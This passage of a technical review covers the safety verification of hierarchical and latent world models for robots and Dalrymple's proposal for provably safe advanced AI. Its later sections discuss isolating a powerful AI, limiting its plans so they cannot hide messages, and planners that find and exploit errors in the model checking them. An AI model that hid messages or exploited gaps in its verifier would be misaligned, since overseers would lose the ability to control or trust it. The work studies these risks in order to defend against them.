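Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. The first is a grid world of nine rooms, each 20 by 20 cells. Its 11 moving obstacles wander at random, follow walls or chase the agent, and can pass from room to room. Touching one costs a life, and power-ups make the agent briefly invincible. The second uses the video game Doom, with eight rooms and enemies that pursue and attack the agent, which can shoot. The agent receives a 60 by 45 pixel image and its own speed, direction and health.

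Because the rooms resemble one another, the team trained only four policies, one for each direction, instead of 36 for the nine-room grid. They then estimated the distribution of entry states by exploring the whole map at random and computed the planner. To test whether the policies and latent models could be reused, they added rooms and obstacles to the grid world and enemies to Doom without changing either.

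| Environment | Obstacles or enemies at the start | Lives | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
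| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

(The observed figures come from test sets of 30 runs, with γ = 0.99.)

In Doom, the predictions were good. They even followed the decline as the number of enemies rose, presumably because the estimated entry states reflected the extra enemies. In the grid world, they were far too optimistic, exceeding the observed discounted value by a factor of about 40 in two of the rows. The observed discounted value is the right comparison because the prediction is itself a discounted value. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between that value and the success rate.

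Most of the error seems to be in how long trips take. In the nine-room grid with three lives, a predicted value of 0.434 would be right for an agent that always reached the goal in about 83 steps. The observed success rate and discounted value correspond to successful trips of about 420 steps. An error about duration matters less for safety than an error about collisions, but the discounted value depends on both, so a verifier can't tell from the prediction which one is wrong.

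The formal bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the models. The estimated upper limits on the loss, at 95% confidence, were between 0.48 and 0.78 for the four grid-world policies and between 0.32 and 0.48 for those in Doom. Even the lowest, 0.32, gives a bound of about 32 on the average gap between two numbers that both lie between 0 and 1. Part of each estimate must come from the obstacles' random movement rather than model error, but the method can't separate the two. The estimates were lower in Doom, where the predictions were also better, so the estimated loss may still be useful for comparing models.

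The controller did better than plain deep Q-learning, which Delgrange and colleagues trained on the whole nine-room grid. The deep Q-learning agent had several advantages, including modern improvements to the algorithm, extra reward for getting closer to the goal, three lives, and a time limit five times as long as in the single rooms. It learned to touch fewer obstacles but struggled to reach the goal. The two-level method had one advantage of its own, since it receives the map and the exits in advance. Its success is a result about learning rather than safety, because a controller that fails in 30% of runs, or even 11%, is far from safe.

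### What the guarantee assumes

The bounds on the loss depend on an encoder for which a fine state is bad if and only if its latent state is bad, and the same must hold for target states. The transition loss can't check this because it only compares latent states with each other. An encoder that mapped every fine state to a single latent state would have a loss of zero, since the latent MDP would always predict the next latent state correctly, even though the stairwell would have the same latent state as everywhere else.

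The assumption is easy to satisfy in a simulator, because the program tracks whether the agent has hit an obstacle and engineers can copy that fact into the latent state. A real robot has to infer it from sensor data. If the robot's encoder classifies one kind of dangerous situation as safe, every later calculation will too, and the loss can be small despite this error.

The method also assumes that every run eventually ends in a reset, whatever the policy does, which a time limit ensures. The remaining conditions are that training covers the states met in use and that the door determines the distribution of entry states. Whether they hold depends on the building and on everything that moves in it.

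Even where these assumptions hold, the theorems give a weaker guarantee than the certificates described earlier. A reach-avoid supermartingale covers every entry state, whereas the transition loss is an average, so it can be small even when the latent MDP has large errors in rare states, which are often the dangerous ones. The estimate of the loss can also be wrong with probability δ (5% in the experiments), and it applies only to the policy that produced the samples. If engineers retrain that policy, they have to estimate the loss again, because the new policy may visit states where the latent MDP is inaccurate. However, the method needs only a simulator, while the certificates need known dynamics.

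### Learning a coarse model for given options

Often the robot already has its options, and the verifier needs only a coarse model that fits them. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, ask what such a model has to keep. Their encoder φ turns each fine state s into a short vector z = φ(s), and they call it dynamics-preserving if it meets two conditions for every option o and every reachable state:

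- The vector predicts where the option ends as well as the full state does: T(s′ | s, o) = T(s′ | φ(s), o).
- The vector also determines, as well as the full state does, whether the option can start.

For "cross room 7", the vector would have to include the robot's position in the doorway, which affects the chance of a fall, but could omit the colour of the walls if it never affects where an option ends.

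Theorem 3.6 states that simulating a sequence of options in the coarse model gives the same distribution of fine states as running it in the fine model if and only if the encoder is dynamics-preserving. The coarse state in this theorem consists of the previous vector, the option just completed and the current vector, because a robot's exact position may depend on where it came from. The planner in Delgrange and colleagues' method stores the previous room for a similar reason.

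A plan therefore has the same value in the coarse model as in the fine one, averaged over the fine states that a coarse state might stand for. Because this is again an average, a safety claim about the worst entry state needs a separate argument. The conditions leave out rewards, so engineers can reuse the coarse model for new tasks, but they may not be able to use it to check a new safety rule. For example, the vector may omit a wet patch on the floor if nobody considered the patch when learning the model and it affects neither where the options end nor whether they can start. The coarse model then can't express a later rule about avoiding the patch. Collisions in the middle of an option have the same problem unless the option stops there.

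According to the paper's Corollary 3.8, a finite set of vectors is enough exactly when every option ends in the same distribution of states wherever it starts. An option that docks the robot at a charger has this property, but "drive two metres forward" does not. The corollary is slightly too strong. If a crossing has one distribution of results from the left side of a doorway and another from the right, two vectors are enough even though the results depend on the start. The claim becomes correct if the crossing counts as two options, one for each side, which is the same remedy as splitting room 7 by entry. Verifiers who want a finite and exact coarse model should therefore prefer options that end in a narrow range of states.

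Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris train the encoder to maximise mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The vector and the option together should reveal as much as possible about the next fine state, and the vector should reveal which options can start. The information lost by using the vector sets an upper bound on the average squared error in the predicted results, and therefore on the loss in value. As with the transition loss, the average error depends on which states the training data contain.

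The model also simplifies timing by storing an option's average duration separately from where the option ends. If half of all crossings take 40 steps and half take 60, the model records 50, and a deadline of 55 steps would look safe even though half the crossings miss it.

The paper tests the method on a simulated four-legged robot in mazes and on a pinball game where the agent sees only pixels. Both require continuous coarse states. Learning the coarse model reduced the experience needed for planning and learning, which is evidence that the method helps agents reach goals efficiently. A verifier would still have to bound the probability of failure, and the finite methods described earlier don't apply directly to continuous states.

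Other conditions allow more merging. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) points out that earlier neural methods for learning bisimulations compare states by the effects of single actions, and defines bisimulation over skills instead. Two cells of a room can then be equivalent for the skill of crossing the room, even if one step to the left leads to different places from each. Cipollone and colleagues show that their realizability condition is weaker than bisimulation, because every exact bisimulation gives a perfectly realizable model but some realizable models correspond to no bisimulation.

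*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) sets an even weaker requirement. Given the full state, a list of possible continuations and a learned encoding, it tests whether all states with the same encoding share at least one acceptable continuation. In room 7, left-hand and right-hand entries could share an encoding if one way of crossing is acceptable from both, even though their chances of success differ. Because the test needs the full state, engineers can run it in a simulator but not on a robot that sees only camera images.

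## Hierarchical latent world models

In a latent world model, an encoder turns each camera image into a vector, a predictor estimates how an action changes that vector, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted result lies close to the vector of a goal image. The model needs no list of states or ready-made options. This works well on short tasks, but on long ones each prediction builds on the errors of the previous one, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. In 2026, several research groups responded by adding a coarser predictor that covers many steps at once, much as "cross room 7" covers about 50 of the robot's steps.

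### Planning at two levels

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), has four learned parts:

- An encoder turns images into vectors for both levels.
- A short-step predictor takes a vector and a motor command and predicts the next vector.
- An action encoder compresses a series of motor commands into a few numbers, called a macro-action.
- A long-step predictor takes a vector and a macro-action and predicts the vector at the end of the series.

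Training needs only recordings, without rewards or labels. For a robot arm, the researchers used about 130 hours of video. They took segments of up to 4 seconds, chose three frames from each as waypoints, and trained the long-step predictor to predict the next waypoint's vector from the current one.

To reach a goal, HWM then does the following:

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
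2. It samples thousands of macro-action sequences, keeps those whose last predicted vector is closest to the goal, samples again around them, and repeats.
3. It takes the first predicted vector of the best sequence as a subgoal.
4. It searches in the same way, using the short-step predictor, for motor commands that lead to the subgoal.
5. It carries out the first of these commands, takes a new image and starts again.

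A macro-action resembles an option, but it has no policy, starting region or stopping rule of its own. It represents a change that is possible according to the long-step predictor, and the lower level must still find commands that produce it.

### What the second level adds

HWM was tested on a real robot arm, in simulated mazes, and on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

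| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup, real arm | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box, real arm | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer, real arm | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

The one-level planner failed with the cup because it always chooses actions that make the scene look more like the goal image, and the arm first has to move away from that arrangement to fetch the cup. When the researchers gave the same planner a hand-made image of the grasp as an intermediate goal, it succeeded in 80% of trials. Its predictions were therefore good enough, but it lacked a subgoal. Model size doesn't explain the Push-T result either, since a one-level model slightly larger than HWM reached only 15% success on the longest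 task.

In an ablation, the researchers compared the prediction errors of the short-step and long-step predictors up to 2 seconds ahead on held-out robot recordings. The short-step predictor needs up to 16 successive predictions to cover this span, while the long-step predictor needs one. The short-step predictor was more accurate up to 1 second ahead, and the long-step predictor was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds.

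Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, use an inequality that helps to explain this. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the predictor magnifies existing errors by a factor of at most L, the error after h predictions is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 11.6 after 50 short steps. A predictor that covers ten steps at a time needs only five predictions, but each may magnify earlier errors by up to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59. If each prediction adds an error of 0.05, the bound falls to 3.7. If each adds 0.159, the most that ten short steps can accumulate, the bound is 11.6 again. Making fewer predictions therefore doesn't lower the bound by itself. The long-step predictor has to be more accurate than a chain of short predictions over the same period, as HWM's is beyond about 1.5 seconds. Zhao and colleagues use the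 inequality to decide how much weight training should give to distant predictions. They assume values for L and ε exist but don't certify any, so a verifier would have to supply them for each level.

### Separate latent spaces and what they leave out

HWM uses the same kind of vector at both levels, so the upper level carries details that matter only for the next moment. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) gives each level its own encoder, which works on the vectors of the level below, and makes each level's steps twice as long as those of the level below. On Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze using images, the system succeeded in 18% of tasks with one level, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level system succeeded nearly twice as often as a version whose levels all shared one latent space. On Push-T, however, the three-level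 system did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts about the scene from the vectors, to see what information each level keeps. The networks could recover the robot's position at every level, but its leg pose was harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, an agent shares four rooms with an object that moves by itself and sometimes jumps to a random place. The upper levels kept the agent's position but lost much of the information about the object's position, because it can't be predicted far ahead.

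This makes planning easier, but it could be disastrous for a safety check. A forklift that crosses the robot's path unpredictably is the kind of thing that training would remove from the upper level, and a coarse model without the forklift can't express a rule about hitting it. The encoder can also lose the robot itself. On recordings of real robots in many places, it kept the background and dropped the arm until Zhang and colleagues added a training term that requires it to preserve information about the robot's actions. They scored the planned arm movements against recorded ones but didn't run them on a robot.

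Zhao and colleagues' system, Dual-WM, has two latent spaces. With goals 50 steps away, it averaged 84.4% over five simulated tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing method on each task. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 69.5%, compared with 61.4%. For the last part of each task, Dual-WM stops using the upper level's subgoals and compares detailed vectors directly with the goal. Zhao and colleagues do this because states that match at the upper level can still differ in ways that matter for finishing the task. Such states can also differ in ways that matter for safety, such as whether a cup is standing or tipping over.

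A coarse predictor can also lose track of time. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026) describes a method that lets each subgoal take a different number of steps and predicts its outcome in a single prediction. Wang and colleagues tested it on graph problems, such as planning routes with a limited travel budget. Training limits how far one ordinary step can move the latent vector and makes each subgoal move it at least a learned distance. If a step moves the vector by at most 0.1 and a subgoal moves it by at least 2, the subgoal must take at least 20 steps. On one set of route problems, this training raised the average reward from 22.8 to 28.6 when every subgoal had the same fixed distance, and to 31.6 when the system learned a distance for each subgoal. However, a verifier checking a deadline needs an upper limit on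 the duration of nearly every run, and this result gives a lower limit on the average duration.

### When a second level made planning worse

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a small latent world model, without retraining the model. On Push-T, the simple version did worse than the original planner at every distance. They then restricted the search to macro-actions close to ones from real recordings and tried two ways of using the plan. The first replans at regular intervals. The second, staged execution, makes one list of subgoals at the start and gives each a fixed amount of time.

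| Goal distance | One level | Two levels, free search | Restricted search, replanning | Restricted search, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 94.0% | 89.3% | – | – |
| 50 steps | 52.7% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| 75 steps | 18.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 22.0% |

To find the fault in the simple version, Caselli and colleagues replaced its subgoals with real later frames from the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could usually follow a good subgoal. They then compared the upper level's predictions for macro-actions from recordings with its predictions for macro-actions that the search had chosen:

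| Prediction | Error with recorded macro-actions | Error with chosen macro-actions |
|---|---|---|
| First subgoal | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| Second and last subgoal | 0.216 | 0.011 |

The search scored a plan only by how close its last vector was to the goal. It could use macro-actions unlike any in the training data, and it found some for which the predictor gave a last vector very close to the goal but a useless first subgoal. The lower level then steered towards that subgoal.

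An error rate measured on recorded plans may not hold for the plans a planner chooses, because the planner picks whichever plans look best, including those that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them. In this test, the error in the first subgoal was more than four times as high for the chosen macro-actions as for recorded ones. A verifier therefore needs either an error bound that holds for every plan the search is allowed to choose, or a search restricted to plans that the bound covers.

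Other systems also limit the search. HWM keeps each number in a macro-action between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of recent training values. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) penalises unusually large latent vectors, which can produce unrealistic transitions. Zhao and colleagues train their macro-actions to follow a standard normal distribution. This raised success on one navigation task from 81% to 93.5% but made predictions slightly less accurate.

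Caselli and colleagues found that the second level helped when the goal was too far away for the one-level planner and the subgoals stayed close to the training data. Staged execution helped at 50 steps, where the initial list of subgoals was still reliable, but at 75 steps the planner needed to correct its plan during execution. They note that HWM did much better with a larger model, so their result applies to small models with frozen lower levels, not to hierarchy in general.

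Planning with latent world models seems to be limited mainly by a lack of good subgoals. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner given subgoals from five steps ahead in an expert's run succeeded in 76% of episodes, compared with 30% when given only the final goal. The paper leaves open how to obtain such subgoals without the expert.

### What a verifier still lacks

These systems shorten the calculation. HWM covers its longest Push-T task with at most five macro-actions and needs up to three times less computation for planning. But its long-step predictor learns only from the waypoints, so the plan doesn't show a collision between two of them. One remedy would be to also train the predictor to tell whether any frame between two waypoints was unsafe. The recordings already contain these frames, so each would only need a safety label.

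Nothing proves that the lower level can reach a subgoal. HWM's planner sometimes produced sensible plans with subgoals the arm could not reach. Limiting macro-actions to four numbers made subgoals easier to reach but did not guarantee that the arm could reach them. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains a model to estimate whether a state is reachable within the remaining steps. Its training examples include states that the system reaches eventually but not in time, so the model has to learn to distinguish them from states reachable in time. The estimate is useful for planning but can be wrong.

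Frequent replanning also complicates verification. On the real arm, HWM chooses a new subgoal after every step, so the arm may never finish the movement that a macro-action describes, and a guarantee about completed options would not apply. Staged execution suits verification better because it fixes the list of subgoals in advance, but it was less successful on the longest task.

Success rates can't fill these gaps. The arm placed the cup in 35 of 50 trials, which supports a true success rate of at least about 0.57 at 95% confidence if the trials are independent. That bound is too high, because the trials covered only ten arrangements, five times each, and repeated trials of the same arrangement usually ended alike. A run in which the arm brushed against something on the way to the goal would also count as a success. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that prediction accuracy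 is evidence for a safety claim only if somebody shows how the predictions affect the system's decisions and their consequences.

### Learning which states are unsafe

A safety filter watches the actions of another controller and overrides those that would lead to danger. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build one inside a latent world model. They label images as safe or unsafe and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for unsafe vectors z. They then look for a function V with

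V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }.

If V(z) is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. This is more useful than the classifier alone because it can warn of a failure before it happens. In a task where a robot has to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, V turned negative at step 14, when the other blocks began to tip. The classifier didn't react until step 28, when they had fallen.

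Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning because their vectors have up to 544 numbers in the simulated car task, far too many to solve for V exactly. For that task, they could also compute the exact answer from the car's true state. The filter kept the car safe when it started from 240 of 250 states where safety was possible. In the block task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%. On a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, it cut the number of runs with spills by 63.6%, though about a quarter of the 15 runs still had a spill.

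Even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that latent safety filters can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations, and treats uncertain latent states as unsafe.

Applying labels at two levels brings its own problems. The ITES system of Gorbov and colleagues applies a learned cost model to both its subgoals and its movements towards them. For the movements, it checks randomly chosen states instead of whole imagined runs, because prediction errors build up over 10 to 20 steps and make training unstable. Sampling states is reasonable for training, but a verifier can't skip any, because a skipped state may contain a violation.

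### Bounding the prediction error

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how this can fail. In the paper's simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors were all wrong but agreed with one another, so the filter based on their disagreement did not intervene and the car crashed.

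Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted vector with the encoding of the image that follows. When recent errors are large, they draw a larger ball around the next prediction and use the lowest safety value inside it. They also changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, a mismatch that could easily arise between levels. Their filter completed more tasks than the earlier filters under such disturbances. The filter that avoids uncertain states had fewer failures, but it often left the arm stuck.

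The method comes with a theorem about how often the real error falls outside the ball. With the settings from their arm simulation and a run of T steps, the share of such steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with probability at least 0.95. For 100 steps, this allows errors outside the ball on 47% of steps. One such step could be enough for an accident, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

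*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a proof. Sensors never give a robot's state exactly, so the method passes a whole set of possible states through the encoder and applies the safety test to the worst vector in the result. In simulation, a drone carrying a hanging load got through a gate safely in all five attempts, compared with one of five when the test used only the most likely state and two of five with a fixed safety margin.

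To carry the safety test over to the real drone, however, Wu and colleagues also have to allow for errors in the latent predictions. The largest error in 547 test steps was 2.46, which made all three of their safety margins negative, so the guarantee doesn't hold. By their formula, the error would have to be about ten times smaller for all three margins to be positive, unless they made the safety condition much stricter. The worst possible error could also be larger than the 2.46 they observed. Their encoder's task was also easier than most, since its input was 16 physical quantities instead of images.

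### Proving that a subgoal is reachable

Exact tools work better when the model keeps the physical state. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), a neural network generates the image that a camera would see from a given position under a range of physical conditions. Standard verification programs can bound nearly all of its layers, so the reachability analysis with boxes described earlier for single options also works here. The proof covers the generated images, so it applies to the real system only if they include what the real camera would show. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) warns that images also make the boxes loose and that tightening them takes a lot of computation. It splits the set of states to keep the boxes small.

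Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, calculate reachable sets in the latent space. They measure prediction errors on recordings held out from training and use these errors to set the size of an error region around each prediction. The planner then computes a tube containing the states that the system could reach, and keeps it inside both the region that a classifier marks as safe and the part of the latent space that the data cover. The system stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ.

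This holds only if the errors during use behave like random draws from the same distribution as the measured errors. A planner that favors plans that the predictor gets wrong would break that condition, as the simple planner's failures in Caselli and colleagues' tests suggest. Keeping the tube close to the data reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

Nath and colleagues use a single level, but a verifier could apply their method to each subgoal in turn. Each tube would have to end inside the set of states where the next one starts, as with the options earlier. Each tube would start from a fresh image, so errors would not build up over the whole trip.

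However, the method would still need the same amount of data. For a plan of T steps, it allows a failure probability of δ/T per step and needs at least T/δ − 1 measured errors to set a finite bound. A trip of 1,000 steps with δ = 0.01 therefore needs 99,999 measurements. If the trip is divided into 20 subgoals of 50 steps that share the risk equally, each subgoal has δ = 0.0005 and also needs 99,999. The subgoals can share these measurements only if the errors follow the same distribution in all 20 rooms. Applying the method to only the 20 long-step predictions would take 1,999 measurements, but the bound would cover only the states at the doors.

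## Prospects for verifying advanced AI systems by this route

Some researchers hope to use such proofs on AI systems far more capable than a warehouse robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three components this would require. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the guarantee concerns the consequences of its outputs.

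The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. The latent world models described in the previous section belong at Level 1, which covers trained black-box simulators. Level 4 requires a model that has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. "Sound abstraction" means a probabilistic version of the simulation relation described earlier, in which the coarse model allows for everything the fine one can do.

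The proposal depends on coarse models because nobody can simulate a power station atom by atom. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximate models, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They acknowledge that a more abstract state space can make verification easier but predictions less accurate. Physics alone is also insufficient, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that have to be learned from data.

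### Dalrymple's plan

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, outlines how this could work for an AI more intelligent than any human:

1. People use AI assistants to formalise scientific models, from quantum chemistry to the atmosphere, and the relations between their levels.
2. They specify which outcomes count as catastrophes, and set a limited task such as supplying clean water.
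3. A powerful AI, isolated from the outside world, searches for a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification.
4. A formally verified program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the plan goes into use for a limited time, after which a timer shuts it down.

The plan is a policy network much smaller than the powerful AI that found it, so the verifier never has to analyse that AI. The timer also keeps the horizon finite. Dalrymple expects the proofs to combine several kinds of argument, including the reach-avoid supermartingales described earlier for single options.

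### The exchange about coarse-graining

A reader of the post doubted that model checking could work here "even in principle", because the world model would have far too many states and actions to list. The reader assumed that Dalrymple had in mind a learned coarse-graining of both. In the reader's view, a verifier that examined fine-grained states would run out of compute before checking them all, while one that merged states would depend on how well they were merged. The reader knew of research on learned coarse-graining but had not seen anyone combine it with formal verification.

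Dalrymple agreed that coarse-graining is critical, that most or all of it would probably be learned, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintained that a program can compute sound probabilistic bounds in finite time even for a model with uncountably many states. If the bounds are too loose, the policy stays contained and the result is disappointing rather than disastrous ("a flop rather than a foom"). He pointed the reader to interval MDPs.

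An interval MDP stores a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability, much as Jothimurugan and colleagues' model does for options. Suppose the robot can stand anywhere in a square of floor near the stairwell, and its chance of falling on the next step ranges from 0.002 at one edge to 0.010 at the other. The interval from 0.002 to 0.010 covers every position in the square, so the calculation can handle a finite number of squares instead of infinitely many positions.

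This partly resolves the reader's dilemma, since poor merging makes the bound loose but not false. However, soundness in finite time is a weak requirement, because "the failure probability is between 0 and 1" is a sound bound that needs no computation. The method is practical only if it can produce a useful bound with a feasible amount of computation. Smaller blocks tighten the bound, but halving their width in each direction multiplies their number by 4 for a position on a floor, by 1,024 for the ten-variable drone, and by about 10³⁰ for a system with 100 variables.

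Better coarse models can tighten the probability bounds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes a method that groups small regions into larger clusters and bounds the probability of reaching each cluster as well as each region. Suppose half a doorway consists of ten small regions, and the robot's probability of reaching each one is at most 0.05. Ten separate intervals allow a total probability of up to 0.5. If the probability of reaching that half of the doorway is never more than 0.08, a single bound on the cluster can exclude totals between 0.08 and 0.5.

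Researchers have also developed methods for learning coarse models. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses samples to learn the actions and probability intervals of a coarse model for nonlinear systems with additive random noise. Delgrange and colleagues' encoder learns which states to merge, but its bounds were too loose to guarantee anything.

Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He wanted AI to help search for proofs, and called a framework for building world models out of parts "the hard part". This brought him fairly close to the reader, who replied that the answer made a lot of sense. Sound bounds do exist, as Dalrymple said, but the reader is right that no available method produces tight ones at this scale. Whether any future method can do so depends a good deal on what the world is like.

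### What the world would have to offer

The savings in the earlier sections came from parts that interact through a few interfaces. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise call for splitting a proof into separate proofs about components, and they cite methods that automatically infer a contract for each interface, since many AI components have no formal specification. But real systems often gain interfaces over time. ARIA (2025), the UK research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, observes that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. A pumping station wired only to its control room is like a room with one door. Once the station is online, it can receive messages from almost anywhere, so its model needs many more entries.

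Repeated parts would also help verification. A memory chip contains millions of copies of the same circuit, so one analysis can cover them all. But families differ from one another, as do companies, and a template wide enough to cover all of them would probably give very loose bounds.

People are a further difficulty because nobody can predict their behaviour accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier check all of them. This is sound if the set is large enough. But if the model lets a warehouse worker do anything physically possible, the worker can always run into the robot, so the verifier can't rule out collisions while the robot is moving. The modeller has to exclude some behaviour, for instance by assuming that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, and then the guarantee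 doesn't cover someone who runs.

The verifier also needs reliable labels for harm. In a robot's building, a stairwell is easy to label. For larger settings, a cautious rule would mark a coarse state unsafe if any of the fine states within it is unsafe. But that rule would mark every state as coarse as "the city on Tuesday" unsafe, because someone could always be hurt somewhere. The specification would have to concern particular harms or the risk that the AI adds.

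Another commenter on Dalrymple's post gave a harder example, in which AI-generated persuasion drives people effectively insane. Recognising this seems to require knowing which arguments mislead people, which in turn seems to require a formal account of human values. Dalrymple replied that his plan penalises policies that make the world diverge from how it would have gone without powerful AI, while leaving human decisions largely open in the model. The search should then avoid policies that influence people. The commenter objected that every useful action has side effects that spread, and asked how to define divergence so that it permits these effects but forbids propaganda. A third participant thought a short time limit would help but still expected some interference with people's values.

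### Systems that exploit gaps in the model

A coarse proof covers only the options it includes, so something must also confine the AI to those options. This is feasible for a warehouse controller, because a small program between the controller and the motors can reject every command except the verified options. A general assistant that writes messages and runs code has no comparable list of options. Dalrymple would avoid this problem by releasing only a small policy, but the powerful AI behind it must then stay isolated. He proposes formally verified software for its computer, strict control of physical access, and limits on the complexity of the AI's plans so that they can't hide messages.

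A capable planner can also find errors in the model without leaving the permitted options. Suppose the coarse model wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as both safe and extremely effective. A planner that tries one plan at random will almost certainly miss the error, but one that compares 100,000 independently chosen plans and takes the highest-rated will find such a plan with probability above 0.9999. Caselli and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the Push-T task.

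Sound bounds prevent this for errors in going from the fine model to the coarse one, because they hold for every permitted plan, but they do not protect against errors in the fine model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. The "flop" in Dalrymple's reply therefore describes only the case where the bounds are loose. If the fine model is wrong, the verifier may approve a dangerous policy.

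Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extending proofs down to tamper-resistant hardware. For self-driving cars, they also want monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and hand control to a backup system when an assumption fails. A monitor can detect only the failures that its sensors reveal, and it must detect them early enough for the backup to act.

### Scepticism and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such claims deserve scepticism because nobody has comparable proofs for present-day technology, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't help make smallpox or that a drone can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were remotely practical, several should already exist. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, list DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early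 applications.

The two positions partly concern different claims. Proving that a machine's software refuses every listed sequence is ordinary software verification, but proving that nobody can use the machine's products to make a pathogen requires a complete list and a model of what customers do with those products. Only the first proof looks practical at present, and it gives less protection than "provably cannot" suggests.

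In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who developed one of the proposals with Max Tegmark, replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems and can instead design new ones that can be verified. Another commenter, who favours designing code for verification, still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". Omohundro has also acknowledged that the AI itself and its social effects are more challenging than software, operating systems and chips, for which effective techniques exist.

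Omohundro believed that AI with PhD-level skill in proving theorems, forecast for 2026, would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. AI has since passed that level, so proofs that were impractical in 2024 may now be feasible. This weakens the argument based on a lack of examples. But a theorem prover needs a model and a specification, and a valid proof can't correct a mistake in either.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and supports a mixture of approaches to AI safety, but thinks many papers claim substantially more than they should.

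A more basic objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of safety over a year of daily steps, ε must be at most about 0.000028. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 109,000 days (300 years) of data without an error. A thousand independent sites could collect the data in under four months, but the resulting bound on ε would apply to the new policy only if that policy encountered model errors no more often than the observed behaviour did.

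They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This doesn't show that a model good enough for verification is possible. An attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs one that is accurate, or errs on the side of caution, for every situation the policy may encounter. Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to build one, but the assumptions could still be false.

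### The state of the work in 2026

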